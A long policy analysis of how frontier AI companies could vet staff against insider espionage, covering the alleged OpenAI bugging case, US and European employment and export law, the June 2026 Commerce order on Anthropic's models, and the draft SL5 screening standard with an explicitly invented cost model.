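In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* reports that investigators found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations at OpenAI in September. Prosecutors say many of the recordings may contain trade secrets and that he was often in contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government.

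Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyer says he has no covert ties to its government. As of late November he faced only an eavesdropping charge, and the judge had questioned keeping him in custody without evidence of a more serious crime. Prosecutors have since asked a judge to order him back into custody, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

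If the allegations are true, a check at hiring might have found nothing. Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025, fourteen months before the recordings that prosecutors describe. He is a US permanent resident, so a rule against hiring people on temporary visas would not have excluded him. Staff found the device without the help of a records search.

Rechecks of criminal and credit records would probably have missed the alleged conduct too. A duty to report foreign contacts, like the one for cleared government staff, might have worked better. AsiaOne reports that a Saudi royal was in regular contact with Alfozan and tried to recruit him for a new AI company. A security officer told of this contact could have asked what the royal wanted. Reporting would also benefit an honest employee with the same job offer, since it would put the contact on record.

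According to a court filing, Alfozan also used an AI tool meant for OpenAI staff to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which of them were likely to meet Saudi ministers. An internal assistant that searches every document an employee is allowed to open makes excessive permissions more dangerous. But if the company logs employees' questions, it can also look for patterns that would merit review, such as an engineer repeatedly asking about executives' travel.

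### What the industry recommends

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices*, a brief from July 2024, tells companies to take five steps against insider threats:

- Give each person the least access the job requires, and make two or more administrators cooperate on critical tasks.
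- Keep accurate records of employees' credentials, permissions and access.
- Monitor what users do and look for unusual activity.
- Label sensitive information.
- Train staff about insider threats, so that colleagues hold one another to account.

This is good advice, but the brief does not mention background checks, at hiring or afterwards. The Forum based the brief on its members' published material and discussions with their security experts, and wanted it to record practices the members agreed on. The members may have disagreed about vetting, or regarded it as a matter for personnel departments.

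The 2024 brief was supposed to begin a series. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists later work on subjects such as AI agents and copying a model by training another on its answers, but none of the later titles up to July 2026 concerns insiders or staff screening. A company cannot learn from the 2024 brief what its competitors consider a reasonable background check.

### Rules in Europe and California

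The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lets AI developers show how they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. In Commitment 6, which METR quotes, signatories promise "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for their models and physical infrastructure, enough to keep the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release acceptable. More detailed measures under the commitment cover the methods. Theft by an employee counts as much as theft by a hacker, so a company that ignored the risks from its own staff would struggle to show it had met the commitment.

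California's Senate Bill 53 mentions insiders more directly. Large developers must publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". A company that said it rechecked certain staff every year would therefore have to do it. This makes published promises more credible, but it also gives lawyers a reason to keep them vague. Unlike the US nuclear rules, the clause prescribes no particular checks.

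### The offer in Memorandum 11

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026, according to *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Most of the memorandum concerns the government's own use of AI, but one paragraph gave the heads of the defence and energy departments, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI.

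The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the things the partnerships "may include", along with sharing threat intelligence and running joint exercises in which experts attack AI systems to find weaknesses. The agencies could therefore carry out the order in full without vetting any engineers. The paragraph on partnerships does not specify which records the agencies would search, who would make the final decision or how an employee could challenge it. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, which may go further.

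This kind of help would fill a gap, since companies cannot search watchlists or intelligence files themselves. DCSA, part of the Defense Department, could check AI staff too, but its backlog of alerts is already growing, so AI companies might have to wait.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* suggests that the government could withhold sensitive counterintelligence information from a company and give it only a recommendation about access. It argues that this would help companies retain foreign researchers, an urgent concern after the Commerce Department briefly cut off foreign staff from two Anthropic models that June. But the employee would have no specific allegation to answer, as in other cases that rest on secret evidence, and the company would not know whether the recommendation was based on solid evidence or rumour. The company would probably follow every negative recommendation,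 because a manager who ignored one and turned out to be wrong would have no defence.

It is unclear whether any company has used the offer. The departments that the memorandum directs to form partnerships with AI companies do not include the Department of Homeland Security, which refused to restore watchlist checks for chemical plants.

In September 2026 technology executives went to Washington to sign the White House Accord, a voluntary 308-word safety agreement. AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry to police itself on safety* summarises it as a promise to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor the companies' own progress. As AP describes them, neither commitment involves vetting anyone, and the internal teams could easily have no role in deciding who gets access to the companies' AI.

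### The threat and the screening

An OpenAI spokesperson told AsiaOne that the company protects itself against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states. In a job advert that Huxiu quotes, Anthropic calls itself one of the world's most attractive targets for state-backed hackers. These companies say they face opponents who can spend years preparing a recruit, yet Anthropic's statement reveals little about its defence beyond "strict personnel vetting". Outsiders cannot tell from that phrase whether the vetting covers contractors, how often the company repeats it, or what happens to an employee who fails.

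AI companies have a reason to say little about their screening, because a spy who knows the questions can prepare answers. But the US rules for security clearances and for screening nuclear plant workers are public. An AI company could likewise publish which jobs it screens and how often it rechecks people without revealing how it detects a false personal history. Investors and customers could then at least compare companies' screening.

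Gekker and colleagues treat personnel vetting for sensitive AI work as a task for companies and governments together, because no company can handle state threats alone. Several of them work for firms that sell AI security services and could profit from some of the paper's recommendations, a conflict they disclose. Their point about vetting is still sound, because even a very strict company would miss things that only a government is likely to know, such as that an applicant's former professor recruits for a foreign intelligence service. Memorandum 11 allows the agencies that hold such information to help a company check its applicants but doesn't require them to.

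## What do employment, privacy and export law allow?

A private AI company in the United States may check a recruit's identity, work history and criminal record, and may ask about foreign contacts. It usually has to give notice and get written consent first, and show the recruit any report that might lead to rejection. It may not reject people because of where they were born. But export law sometimes requires a company to keep technology from staff who are foreign citizens. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's two most advanced models.

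### What an employer may check

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when an employer buys a report from a background-check firm. Despite its name, it covers criminal and employment records as well as credit. The employer has to take four steps:

1. Tell the applicant, in a separate document, that it may order a report.
2. Get the applicant's written permission.
3. Before refusing someone because of the report, provide a copy and a summary of the person's rights.
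4. After refusing, send a final notice that names the firm and explains how to dispute mistakes.

Like TSA's preliminary refusal of a port card, the third step lets the applicant correct an error before the employer's decision is final.

California's fair-chance law bars most employers from asking about convictions until they have made a conditional offer. To withdraw the offer over a conviction, an employer must consider how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and how it relates to the job, and must let the applicant respond. A company in San Francisco therefore can't automatically apply TSA's list of disqualifying offences unless another law requires it to, but it can use a list to decide which cases need a closer look.

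California also restricts credit checks on employees, but makes an exception for jobs with access to trade secrets, which probably covers most research posts at an AI company. Some security officers recommend that AI companies use polygraphs, but these are inaccurate, and a 1988 federal law bars most private employers from using them to screen staff.

### Should candidates see what a counter-intelligence check finds?

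Most frontier AI companies are headquartered in California, so they must also follow the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA). According to Just Security, an employer that orders an "investigative consumer report" from an outside firm must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written authorisation and let the person request a copy. A specialist firm's report on a recruit's foreign ties would normally fall under this law.

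Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer, co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies and universities resist economic espionage. In *Written Testimony* to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Lyons (2026) argued that ICRAA in effect prevents companies from checking employees for foreign influence, because a counter-intelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". He asked Congress to override the state law and give technology companies federal authority to run these checks.

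His worry is reasonable. Suppose an investigator finds that an applicant's former co-author recruits for a foreign intelligence service. If the applicant is a spy and reads this in the report, the service learns that somebody has identified its recruiter. It can then use a different recruiter and make sure its next applicant has never published with the identified one.

But Lyons overstates the legal problem, because ICRAA doesn't prohibit the check. The law mainly covers reports from outside firms, so a company that uses its own analysts avoids most of the duties, although it may still have to hand over public records it finds. An employer also doesn't have to give advance notice when it orders a report because it suspects misconduct, such as an engineer stealing files. The conflict therefore mostly concerns recruits and routine rechecks, where the company has no particular suspicion.

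The argument for the candidate's right is that records are often wrong or incomplete. Port workers won about 99 percent of their decided challenges in 2009, which they could do only because TSA had told them what it had found. Foreign-influence checks are probably more prone to error than criminal record checks, since investigators have to match names across languages without fingerprints. Suppose a report says that an applicant called Wei Zhang is a director of a state-backed chip company in Shenzhen. Many people share that name, and she may be able to prove within a day that the director is somebody else, but only if she sees the report. Otherwise she may lose the job without knowing why, and other AI companies that use the same screening firm may reject her too. Secrecy would also make it hard for anyone to notice if the firm flagged mostly people with Chinese names.

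The government usually withholds less from people than Lyons would allow companies to withhold. Clearance applicants normally get a statement of reasons. Nuclear operators may remove the names of sources from a worker's file, but the worker can see the rest. Congress could similarly require AI companies to give candidates the facts that count against them, in enough detail to answer, while letting the companies withhold how they learned those facts. In cases like the co-author example, even the fact reveals something, so an independent reviewer would need to see the whole file. This would protect candidates less than they are protected now, and Congress should limit it to a few posts.

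Just Security also prefers a narrow override, in which Congress would set aside only ICRAA's procedural requirements, and only for defined sensitive AI roles. Its other suggestion is that the government give a recommendation without the evidence behind it. This would avoid the state law but leave the candidate with even less information to respond to.

### Criminal records and monitoring in Europe

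An AI company can't simply use its American checks in its London, Paris or Zurich offices. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a private employer may process criminal records only where EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. The checks an employer may run therefore vary by country and often by job. Britain kept largely the same rules after it left the EU, and Switzerland has its own.

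Consent carries less legal weight in Europe than in the United States. European regulators generally doubt that an employee can freely refuse an employer's request, so a signed form may not make a check lawful. The employer needs another legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on the employee, and should collect no more than it needs. A company could probably justify examining the outside business interests of someone who can copy model weights, but it would have much more trouble justifying the same check on a receptionist.

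The same principle limits monitoring. Employers normally have to tell staff what they record and why, and assess the risks before they introduce intrusive systems. Logging every command on the servers that hold the weights is fairly easy to defend because the purpose is clear and the logs cover work, but reading employees' private messages is harder to defend. In Germany, a company's works council (the staff's elected representatives) must also agree to software that can monitor employees' behaviour.

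Europeans can ask to see the personal data an employer holds about them, so the company would face the same conflict in Europe as in California. National laws allow some exceptions, for instance to protect other people or an investigation, but a regulator would be unlikely to accept an employer applying an exception to every vetting file.

### Citizenship, national origin and deemed exports

Two American laws limit how an employer can use nationality. Civil rights law prohibits discrimination based on national origin, meaning the country a person or their ancestors came from. Immigration law prohibits most employers from preferring citizens over certain other workers in hiring and firing.

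Both have narrow national-security exceptions. Employers may turn down someone who fails a security requirement, such as a clearance, that a statute or executive order imposes on the post. They may hire only citizens if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. A company's own security policy is not enough. Neither exception would protect an AI company that decided on its own to bar people born in China from working on its models.

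Export law uses a different distinction, between foreign persons and everyone else. The Export Administration Regulations control technology with both civilian and military uses. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". A company that would need a licence to send controlled source code to China therefore needs one before a Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa can read it in San Francisco. It doesn't need one for a Chinese citizen with a green card, because permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

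| Worker | Can a deemed-export licence be necessary? | Does immigration law ban hiring discrimination by citizenship? |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen | No | Yes |
| Permanent resident | No | Usually |
| Refugee or person with asylum | No | Yes |
| Holder of a temporary work visa | Yes, depending on the technology and country | No |

The ban on national-origin discrimination protects all four. An employer that advertises a job for "US citizens only" because of export controls has usually misread the rules, since it doesn't need a licence to give the work to permanent residents or refugees either. It is also safer to ask everyone about export status, and to do so after making an offer.

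For most AI work, it is unclear when an export licence is required. A rule of January 2025 extended export controls to model weights, but the Trump administration decided not to enforce it, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. However, Just Security argues that some of a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. An employee who tests whether an unreleased model can help design a chemical weapon could receive controlled information that nobody knew the model would produce.

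### Technology control plans

Chip makers, aerospace firms and universities have for decades managed deemed exports with technology control plans, which set out who may have which technology and under what conditions. According to Just Security, Commerce looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. A good plan gives most employees the technology they need and isolates the few tasks that require a licence.

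An AI company would have to change one part of the usual plan, the log of who opened which file. That log works when the controlled information is already in a file, but a model can generate such information on request, so the company has to log what employees ask and what the model replies. In Europe, these logs would raise the privacy questions above.

If an employee needs a licence, the company applies for that person individually and includes a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. The employee can't do the controlled work while waiting. Exceptions cover nationals of some partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Under separate, stricter rules on military technology, officials have a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals. A company may therefore have to keep these employees out of tests designed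 to produce weapons information, while letting them use the model for other work.

The military rules nevertheless contain a useful precedent for judging individuals. For certain transfers, nationality alone does not prohibit access. The employer can screen its staff for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals.

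### The order of June 2026

Before June 2026, Trump administration officials considered barring foreign employees of US AI companies from accessing frontier models, Just Security reports, citing The Information. Industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order on AI that June.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an order that had much the same effect at one company. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any export of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models, "including deemed export", to any foreign person anywhere. The letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. Both products use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was the public version, with stronger safeguards, while Mythos 5 had some of them removed for cybersecurity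 work.

The letter gave no specific reason. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had seen the technique find a few minor software flaws that were already known. It said other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic complied with the order but called it disproportionate.

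According to the statement, the order covered "foreign national Anthropic employees". That phrase would include green-card holders, while the letter's term, "foreign person", normally would not. A company that had only a few hours to comply and risked criminal penalties would probably choose the wider reading. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that many of Anthropic's employees were foreign nationals, but the company has not published a number.

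Anthropic also couldn't separate foreign customers from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers. The restrictions then came off in stages:

| Date | What Commerce did | What it meant for Anthropic's foreign staff |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Required a licence for both models | They lost access to both |
| 26 June | Exempted approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff for Mythos 5 | They could use Mythos 5 again, but not Fable 5 |
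| 30 June | Withdrew the controls on both | They no longer needed a licence for either |

The staff therefore needed a licence for Mythos 5 for 14 days and for Fable 5 for 18. Mayer Brown says the second letter came one week after the first, but the dates it gives are two weeks apart. ARY News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026), a Reuters report, says that more than 100 companies and institutions regained Mythos 5 on 26 June. For the next four days, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could use Mythos 5 without a licence but still needed one for Fable 5, which has more safeguards.

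The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that, in return for the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for releasing them and future models, and report malicious activity. None of these commitments concerns staff vetting. That suggests foreign employees were never the main worry, and the order would have been a poor remedy if they had been. Stopping a Canadian engineer from using Fable 5 does not fix a bypass that an American customer could also use.

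The legal basis was weak in places. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if they don't receive the technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have it. The letter relied partly on rules about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but applied to all foreign persons worldwide.

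These objections are strongest for customers, and they apply almost as well to a foreign employee who only types questions into the model. But some of Anthropic's engineers can read its source code or copy its model weights, and giving a foreign engineer that access looks much more like an ordinary deemed export.

A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the withdrawal may have left the court with little to decide. The government could still issue a similar order. Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* that its last letter "reserves the right to reevaluate" if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change. The withdrawal also covers only those models, so any company could receive a similar order about its next model.

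Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warns that a deemed export could occur if foreign employees or contractors use a controlled model indirectly, or if a company's systems automatically send their requests to it. To prepare for an order like this one, an AI company could record each worker's export status and link it to every account and AI agent the worker uses. It could then obey the order without shutting out everyone else.

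### Should AI companies exclude foreign staff?

A general exclusion of foreign researchers would deprive American AI of a large share of its talent. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023. That figure includes people who have since become citizens, so it overstates how many a ban on foreign persons would remove. In a separate count, 38 percent of authors at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier.

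Many Chinese AI researchers stay in the United States. 24 Kanal, a Ukrainian news site, describes a Carnegie Endowment study that followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers. Six years after the first survey, 87 were in the United States, including 41 at American companies. The site also reports that China planned to require top engineers at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get government permission before travelling abroad, to stop them from leaving for America. A US ban would help China keep those engineers.

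Supporters of tighter limits argue that China can coerce its citizens into spying. A 2017 Chinese law obliges citizens to help the state's intelligence services, and Lyons says those who refuse face prison. The state can also put pressure on people through their relatives in China. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee want to restrict Chinese nationals' access to the Energy Department's national laboratories. *Senate Republicans Push to Restrict Chinese Access to US National Labs* (2026) reports that the laboratories recorded more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in fiscal year 2025, which the senators call a "systemic exposure". That figure counts opportunities for theft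 and doesn't show how many visitors stole anything.

A better argument for excluding people by citizenship is that screening is weak, while citizenship is at least easy to verify. If a well-trained agent can pass every check of contacts and conduct, those checks don't protect the company from the attacker it fears most.

Citizenship is a poor guide to who can be coerced. A naturalised American with parents in Shanghai is as easy to threaten as a colleague on a visa, but a ban on foreign persons would miss her. It would also have missed Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, because he has a green card. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team called in April 2026 for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for foreign AI workers. That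 would help companies keep these workers and would end the export licence problem, but it wouldn't make their relatives any safer.

A ban would exclude many honest employees even if citizenship did predict spying. As a rough example, suppose an AI company has 3,000 staff, of whom 1,200 are foreign persons and three are spies, and that a foreign person is five times as likely as anyone else to be a spy. Excluding all 1,200 would remove two or three spies on average, along with about 520 honest employees for each spy. The foreign intelligence service would then recruit among the remaining 1,800.

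A ban covering only the 30 people who can copy the weights might move about 12 of them to other work. The case for exclusion is strongest here, because few people would have to move and the possible loss is enormous. But a company can also afford to investigate 30 people thoroughly, and it may have to do that instead, because a ban that the government doesn't require could break discrimination law.

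Screening based on contacts and conduct can still exclude people by nationality. Almost every Chinese researcher has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, such as their parents, and a careless reviewer could treat every weekly phone call as a warning. The reviewer should instead ask what the relative does, whether a government could use the relationship, and whether the employee disclosed it. The company should ask the same questions of US-born employees, some of whom have foreign business partners.

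Both recent criminal cases involved conduct that such questions might have brought out. Lyons says that Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets, openly promoted the stolen designs to investors in China as his own company's advantage. A search for outside businesses might have found that company. Dwoskin and colleagues report that Alfozan was a part-time partner at a venture capital fund focused on the Middle East. The second job was lawful, but his employer would want to know about it. Prosecutors allege that a Saudi military official bought the tickets that Alfozan's wife and son used to leave for Saudi Arabia in October, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026).

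Alfozan's lawyer told The National that "where someone was born is not evidence of anything" (*OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*, 2026). The law holds employers to roughly that rule, which doesn't stop them from asking about a fund or a foreign official. But the arrest has increased pressure on foreign staff as a group. The chair of Humans First, an advocacy group that wants stricter oversight of AI, has since called their access to sensitive information a national security threat, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*.

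Lyons wants much tougher action against Chinese espionage but opposes treating Chinese people as the enemy, because the Chinese state often coerces or deceives them. He proposes that the government name the recruitment programmes and front organisations that collect technology, and make it a crime to knowingly take their money. Employers could then act on evidence of such payments rather than on where someone was born. He would also offer protection to researchers who report pressure from a government. Researchers with family in China are less likely to report such pressure to a company that excludes people for having relatives there.

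## How could a screening programme for AI staff be built?

The most detailed plan for screening AI staff is the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sorts every job at a company into one of five levels according to what the jobholder can access. Its personnel rules cover checks, monitoring and access, but not appeals, waivers or the protection of staff who report safety concerns. The draft also leaves open whether a private company can screen people well enough without the government's help.

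### Five levels of access

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. Its 100-person technical team includes security engineers from frontier AI companies. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief for their help, but that doesn't mean either of them endorses every rule in the draft.

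A company following the draft assigns each position a sensitivity level and reviews it every year. Duties accumulate from one level to the next:

| Level | Screening and monitoring | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A disclosure form, criminal record checks and account audits | Sign a confidentiality agreement and acknowledge monitoring |
| SenL-3 | The form, with closer monitoring | Report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
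| SenL-4 | The form, plus interviews with the employee and referees | Give notice of travel and accept dual authorisation |
| SenL-5 | The form and interviews, with intensive monitoring | Follow special rules for custodians of the weights and accept restrictions after leaving |

The draft calls the form a "Private SF-86", after the government questionnaire. The company can check the answers only against sources open to a private employer. It also has less power to deter lies because, as Gekker and colleagues point out, a false statement in a government investigation can have legal consequences beyond losing the job.

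Under the draft, staff would undergo rescreening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, and also after a move to a higher level or a warning from monitoring. Nuclear plants repeat their checks every three to five years. The draft's interval varies surprisingly little between levels, so a receptionist would be rescreened almost as often as someone who can copy the weights.

Just Security proposes a lighter scheme for most staff, which would check only their export status and whether they appear on official lists. People who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would answer questions about foreign contacts. Only the few who can move weights or disable safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire. This plan is better for the lower levels, especially under European privacy law.

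At the top level, the draft restricts entry to "Red Zones", the hardened areas that contain its protected network. People with SenL-5 may enter unescorted, but everyone else, including SenL-4 staff, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit. Two authorised people must be present at all times.

This rule could make the top level much larger than its description as a group of weight custodians suggests. The draft puts every access point to the protected network inside a Red Zone, and researchers also use that network for experiments that don't touch the weights. A researcher who works there every day would need either SenL-5 or someone to accompany them at all times. A large AI company could end up with hundreds of people at SenL-5, though some of RAND's experts wanted only a few dozen to have access to weights.

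### The government route added in June

The SL5 Task Force updated the web edition of its standard on 4 June 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*). The Task Force's revised screening rule, *Personnel Screening*, gives companies two options. Under a government partnership, officials would use their existing powers to investigate staff and decide whether to clear them, and would set the schedule for rechecks. Alternatively, a company could run the five-level system itself.

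The Task Force thinks the partnership would give the strongest assurance, but says it might need a new law. The company-run system could start without the government, though it would work better if agencies shared information. A day after the update, Memorandum 11 told agencies to develop partnerships that could include help with vetting.

The revised rule no longer mentions the Private SF-86 or the interviews, and it describes vetting at the highest levels as "an active area of research". The rule applies to people with unescorted access to the "Weight Enclaves", the inner systems that work directly with the weights. If the Task Force narrowed its Red Zone rule in the same way, far fewer people would need SenL-5.

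The Task Force leaves the definitions of the levels, the adjudication criteria and the controls on provisional access to a separate SenL Framework Document. A contributor called luiscosio explains in a forum comment that the framework first labels assets, such as weights, training data and tools for AI agents, then attaches controls to each label.

SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* leaves open how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard, how far a company can monitor people under privacy laws in California and Illinois, and whether private vetting can ever be enough for SL5. The last question is the most serious, because the draft assumes an attacker with the resources to train a recruit for years.

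### Formal clearances or tailored checks

Gekker and colleagues describe two ways the government could help. It could extend formal clearances to AI researchers in sensitive jobs. Their company would first obtain a facility clearance, which approves the organisation, and then employ specialist security officers to manage it. Alternatively, the government could run selected checks, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence services, without issuing a clearance.

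Security clearances would screen staff and also let a company see classified warnings about the spies targeting it. But US clearances generally go only to citizens, so a company that required one for every sensitive post would lose many of its best researchers. Tailored checks could cover foreign staff and leave out questions that have little to do with stealing AI technology. Tailored checks are the better choice unless the job involves classified information.

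The paper's expert ranking gives modest support to enhanced government background checks, which came tenth for cost-effectiveness. This measure compares a proposal's importance with the effort required and the work already under way. Fourteen workshop participants scored the proposals' importance, and seven other experts rated their difficulty. With so few people scoring, a couple of different opinions could have moved background checks off the list.

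Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that tests and audits AI security, and two of them co-founded it and own shares. Irregular staff also helped design the interviews and workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. Neither company's disclosed business is staff vetting, so these conflicts matter more for the paper's advice on audits and agents than for its advice on vetting. RAND had independent reviewers examine the paper, and they knew about the conflicts.

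Both documents favour graded levels and government help, but the draft SL5 standard acknowledges contributions from three of the paper's authors, so this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

### Who should run the programme?

An AI company could run the programme alone, share it with competitors through an industry body, or hand it to the government:

| Test | Company alone | Industry body | Government |
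|---|---|---|---|
| Access to intelligence records | None | None without an agreement | Yes |
| Speed | Fast if it has enough staff | Depends on its funding | Often slow |
| Portability | Poor | Good among members | Good between agencies |
| Fairness | The company judges its own decisions | Outsiders can hear appeals, but a mistake can follow someone everywhere | Formal appeals, but secret evidence and little court review |
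| Risk of political misuse | Managers may punish critics | Members may blacklist people | Officials may punish people or companies |

Constantin reports that companies have tried to narrow the intelligence gap by hiring former intelligence staff. These recruits know how spies work, but they can't bring their old agency's files with them. Companies can screen faster than government agencies because they can add screeners when they plan to hire.

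Government background checks may become faster. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a DCSA official who wants AI to make "these little tiny decisions" and pass the results to a human. The "months to hours" claim probably applies to parts of the process rather than a whole clearance, and DCSA's backlog of alerts was still growing in mid-2026.

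An industry vetting body would help people who change employers, since a second company could reuse the first one's investigation. Gekker and colleagues want AI companies to create a similar body for sharing information about threats and incidents, but warn that such sharing raises antitrust and liability problems. These problems would be worse for a vetting body because there are few frontier AI companies, and if they all acted on one mistaken refusal, the person could have nowhere left to work. The body should therefore share facts rather than a verdict, and each company should make its own decision.

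Political misuse is the main argument against giving the government the final say. The White House memorandum that offers vetting help also orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on. CFR says many observers see the contract rule as a response to a legal battle involving the Pentagon. DCSA is part of the same department, so a company in such a dispute could see its engineers' approvals slow down and have trouble proving why.

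The government's recent handling of AI models is not reassuring either. It has been developing a framework for examining new models before release. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* reports that the work seemed to go on for eight weeks without published criteria or deadlines. The White House intends to keep the framework secret. If officials vetted people this way, a rejected engineer would not know which rule to challenge.

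The best arrangement is probably to divide the work. The company would decide which jobs need access and who gets it. An industry body would investigate people, store the results and appoint independent reviewers for appeals. The government's only role would be to tell a few cleared reviewers at that body whether it has evidence that a person is working for, or under pressure from, a foreign intelligence service. Those cleared reviewers could read the evidence, so they could reject accusations based on rumour or a political grudge.

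Intelligence agencies might refuse to show outsiders their sources. The company would then have to either accept an unexplained recommendation or do without one. For most jobs, it should do without. For the few people who can copy the weights, the company might reasonably act on the recommendation, provided it offers them other work at the same pay.

### A programme for 5,000 people

Suppose an AI company with 5,000 staff adopts the draft and applies the Red Zone rule literally, so that 650 people need SenL-5. Every number below is invented except the 18- and 13-month intervals:

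| Level | Staff | Months between rescreens | Rescreens a year | Hours each | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | 1,800 | 18 | 1,200 | 2 | 4% |
| SenL-2 | 1,250 | 17 | 882 | 2 | 4% |
| SenL-3 | 800 | 16 | 600 | 6 | 8% |
| SenL-4 | 500 | 15 | 400 | 20 | 15% |
| SenL-5 | 650 | 13 | 600 | 30 | 15% |

Deeper checks flag more people because they cover more of a person's life. We assume that one flag in ten leads to a loss of access, that half of the people who lose access appeal, and that each screener works 1,600 hours a year. To estimate the waiting time, we treat the adjudicators as a single desk that can close 300 flagged cases a year and use the queue formula from the section on enrolment.

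Now suppose the company redesigns its research network so that only 65 people need SenL-5, and moves the other 585 to SenL-3:

| Yearly result (invented) | 650 people at SenL-5 | 65 people at SenL-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rescreens | 3,682 | 3,581 |
| Hours of screening | 33,800 | 20,200 |
| Screeners needed | 21 | 13 |
| Flags | 281 | 235 |
| People who lose access | 28 | 24 |
| Appeals | 14 | 12 |
| Average time to resolve a flag | 19 days | 6 days |

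The number of rescreens hardly changes, but the hours fall by 40 percent because far fewer people need interviews. If a SenL-5 rescreen took 15 hours instead of 30, the saving would be only 22 percent. Flags fall by only a sixth, but the waiting time falls by more than two-thirds because the adjudicators were working close to their limit.

The company could also add government-style automated record checks. At the rate DCSA reported in late 2025, checks on 5,000 people would produce about 226 alerts a year on top of these flags. Under either plan, the desk would receive more cases than it could close, so the company would have to hire adjudicators before switching the alerts on.

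Spies are so rare that most people who lose access would be innocent of spying. Some might have lied about a debt or ignored a security rule, but the company should not treat them as suspected spies.

The first round of screening would be the hardest. The Task Force wants companies to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. If a first screening takes as long as a rescreen, the larger plan would require about 40,400 hours of work in those six months, or 50 screeners, and the smaller plan would require 33 screeners. A company that may need SL5 should therefore screen its likely custodians early, while it can still work at an ordinary pace.

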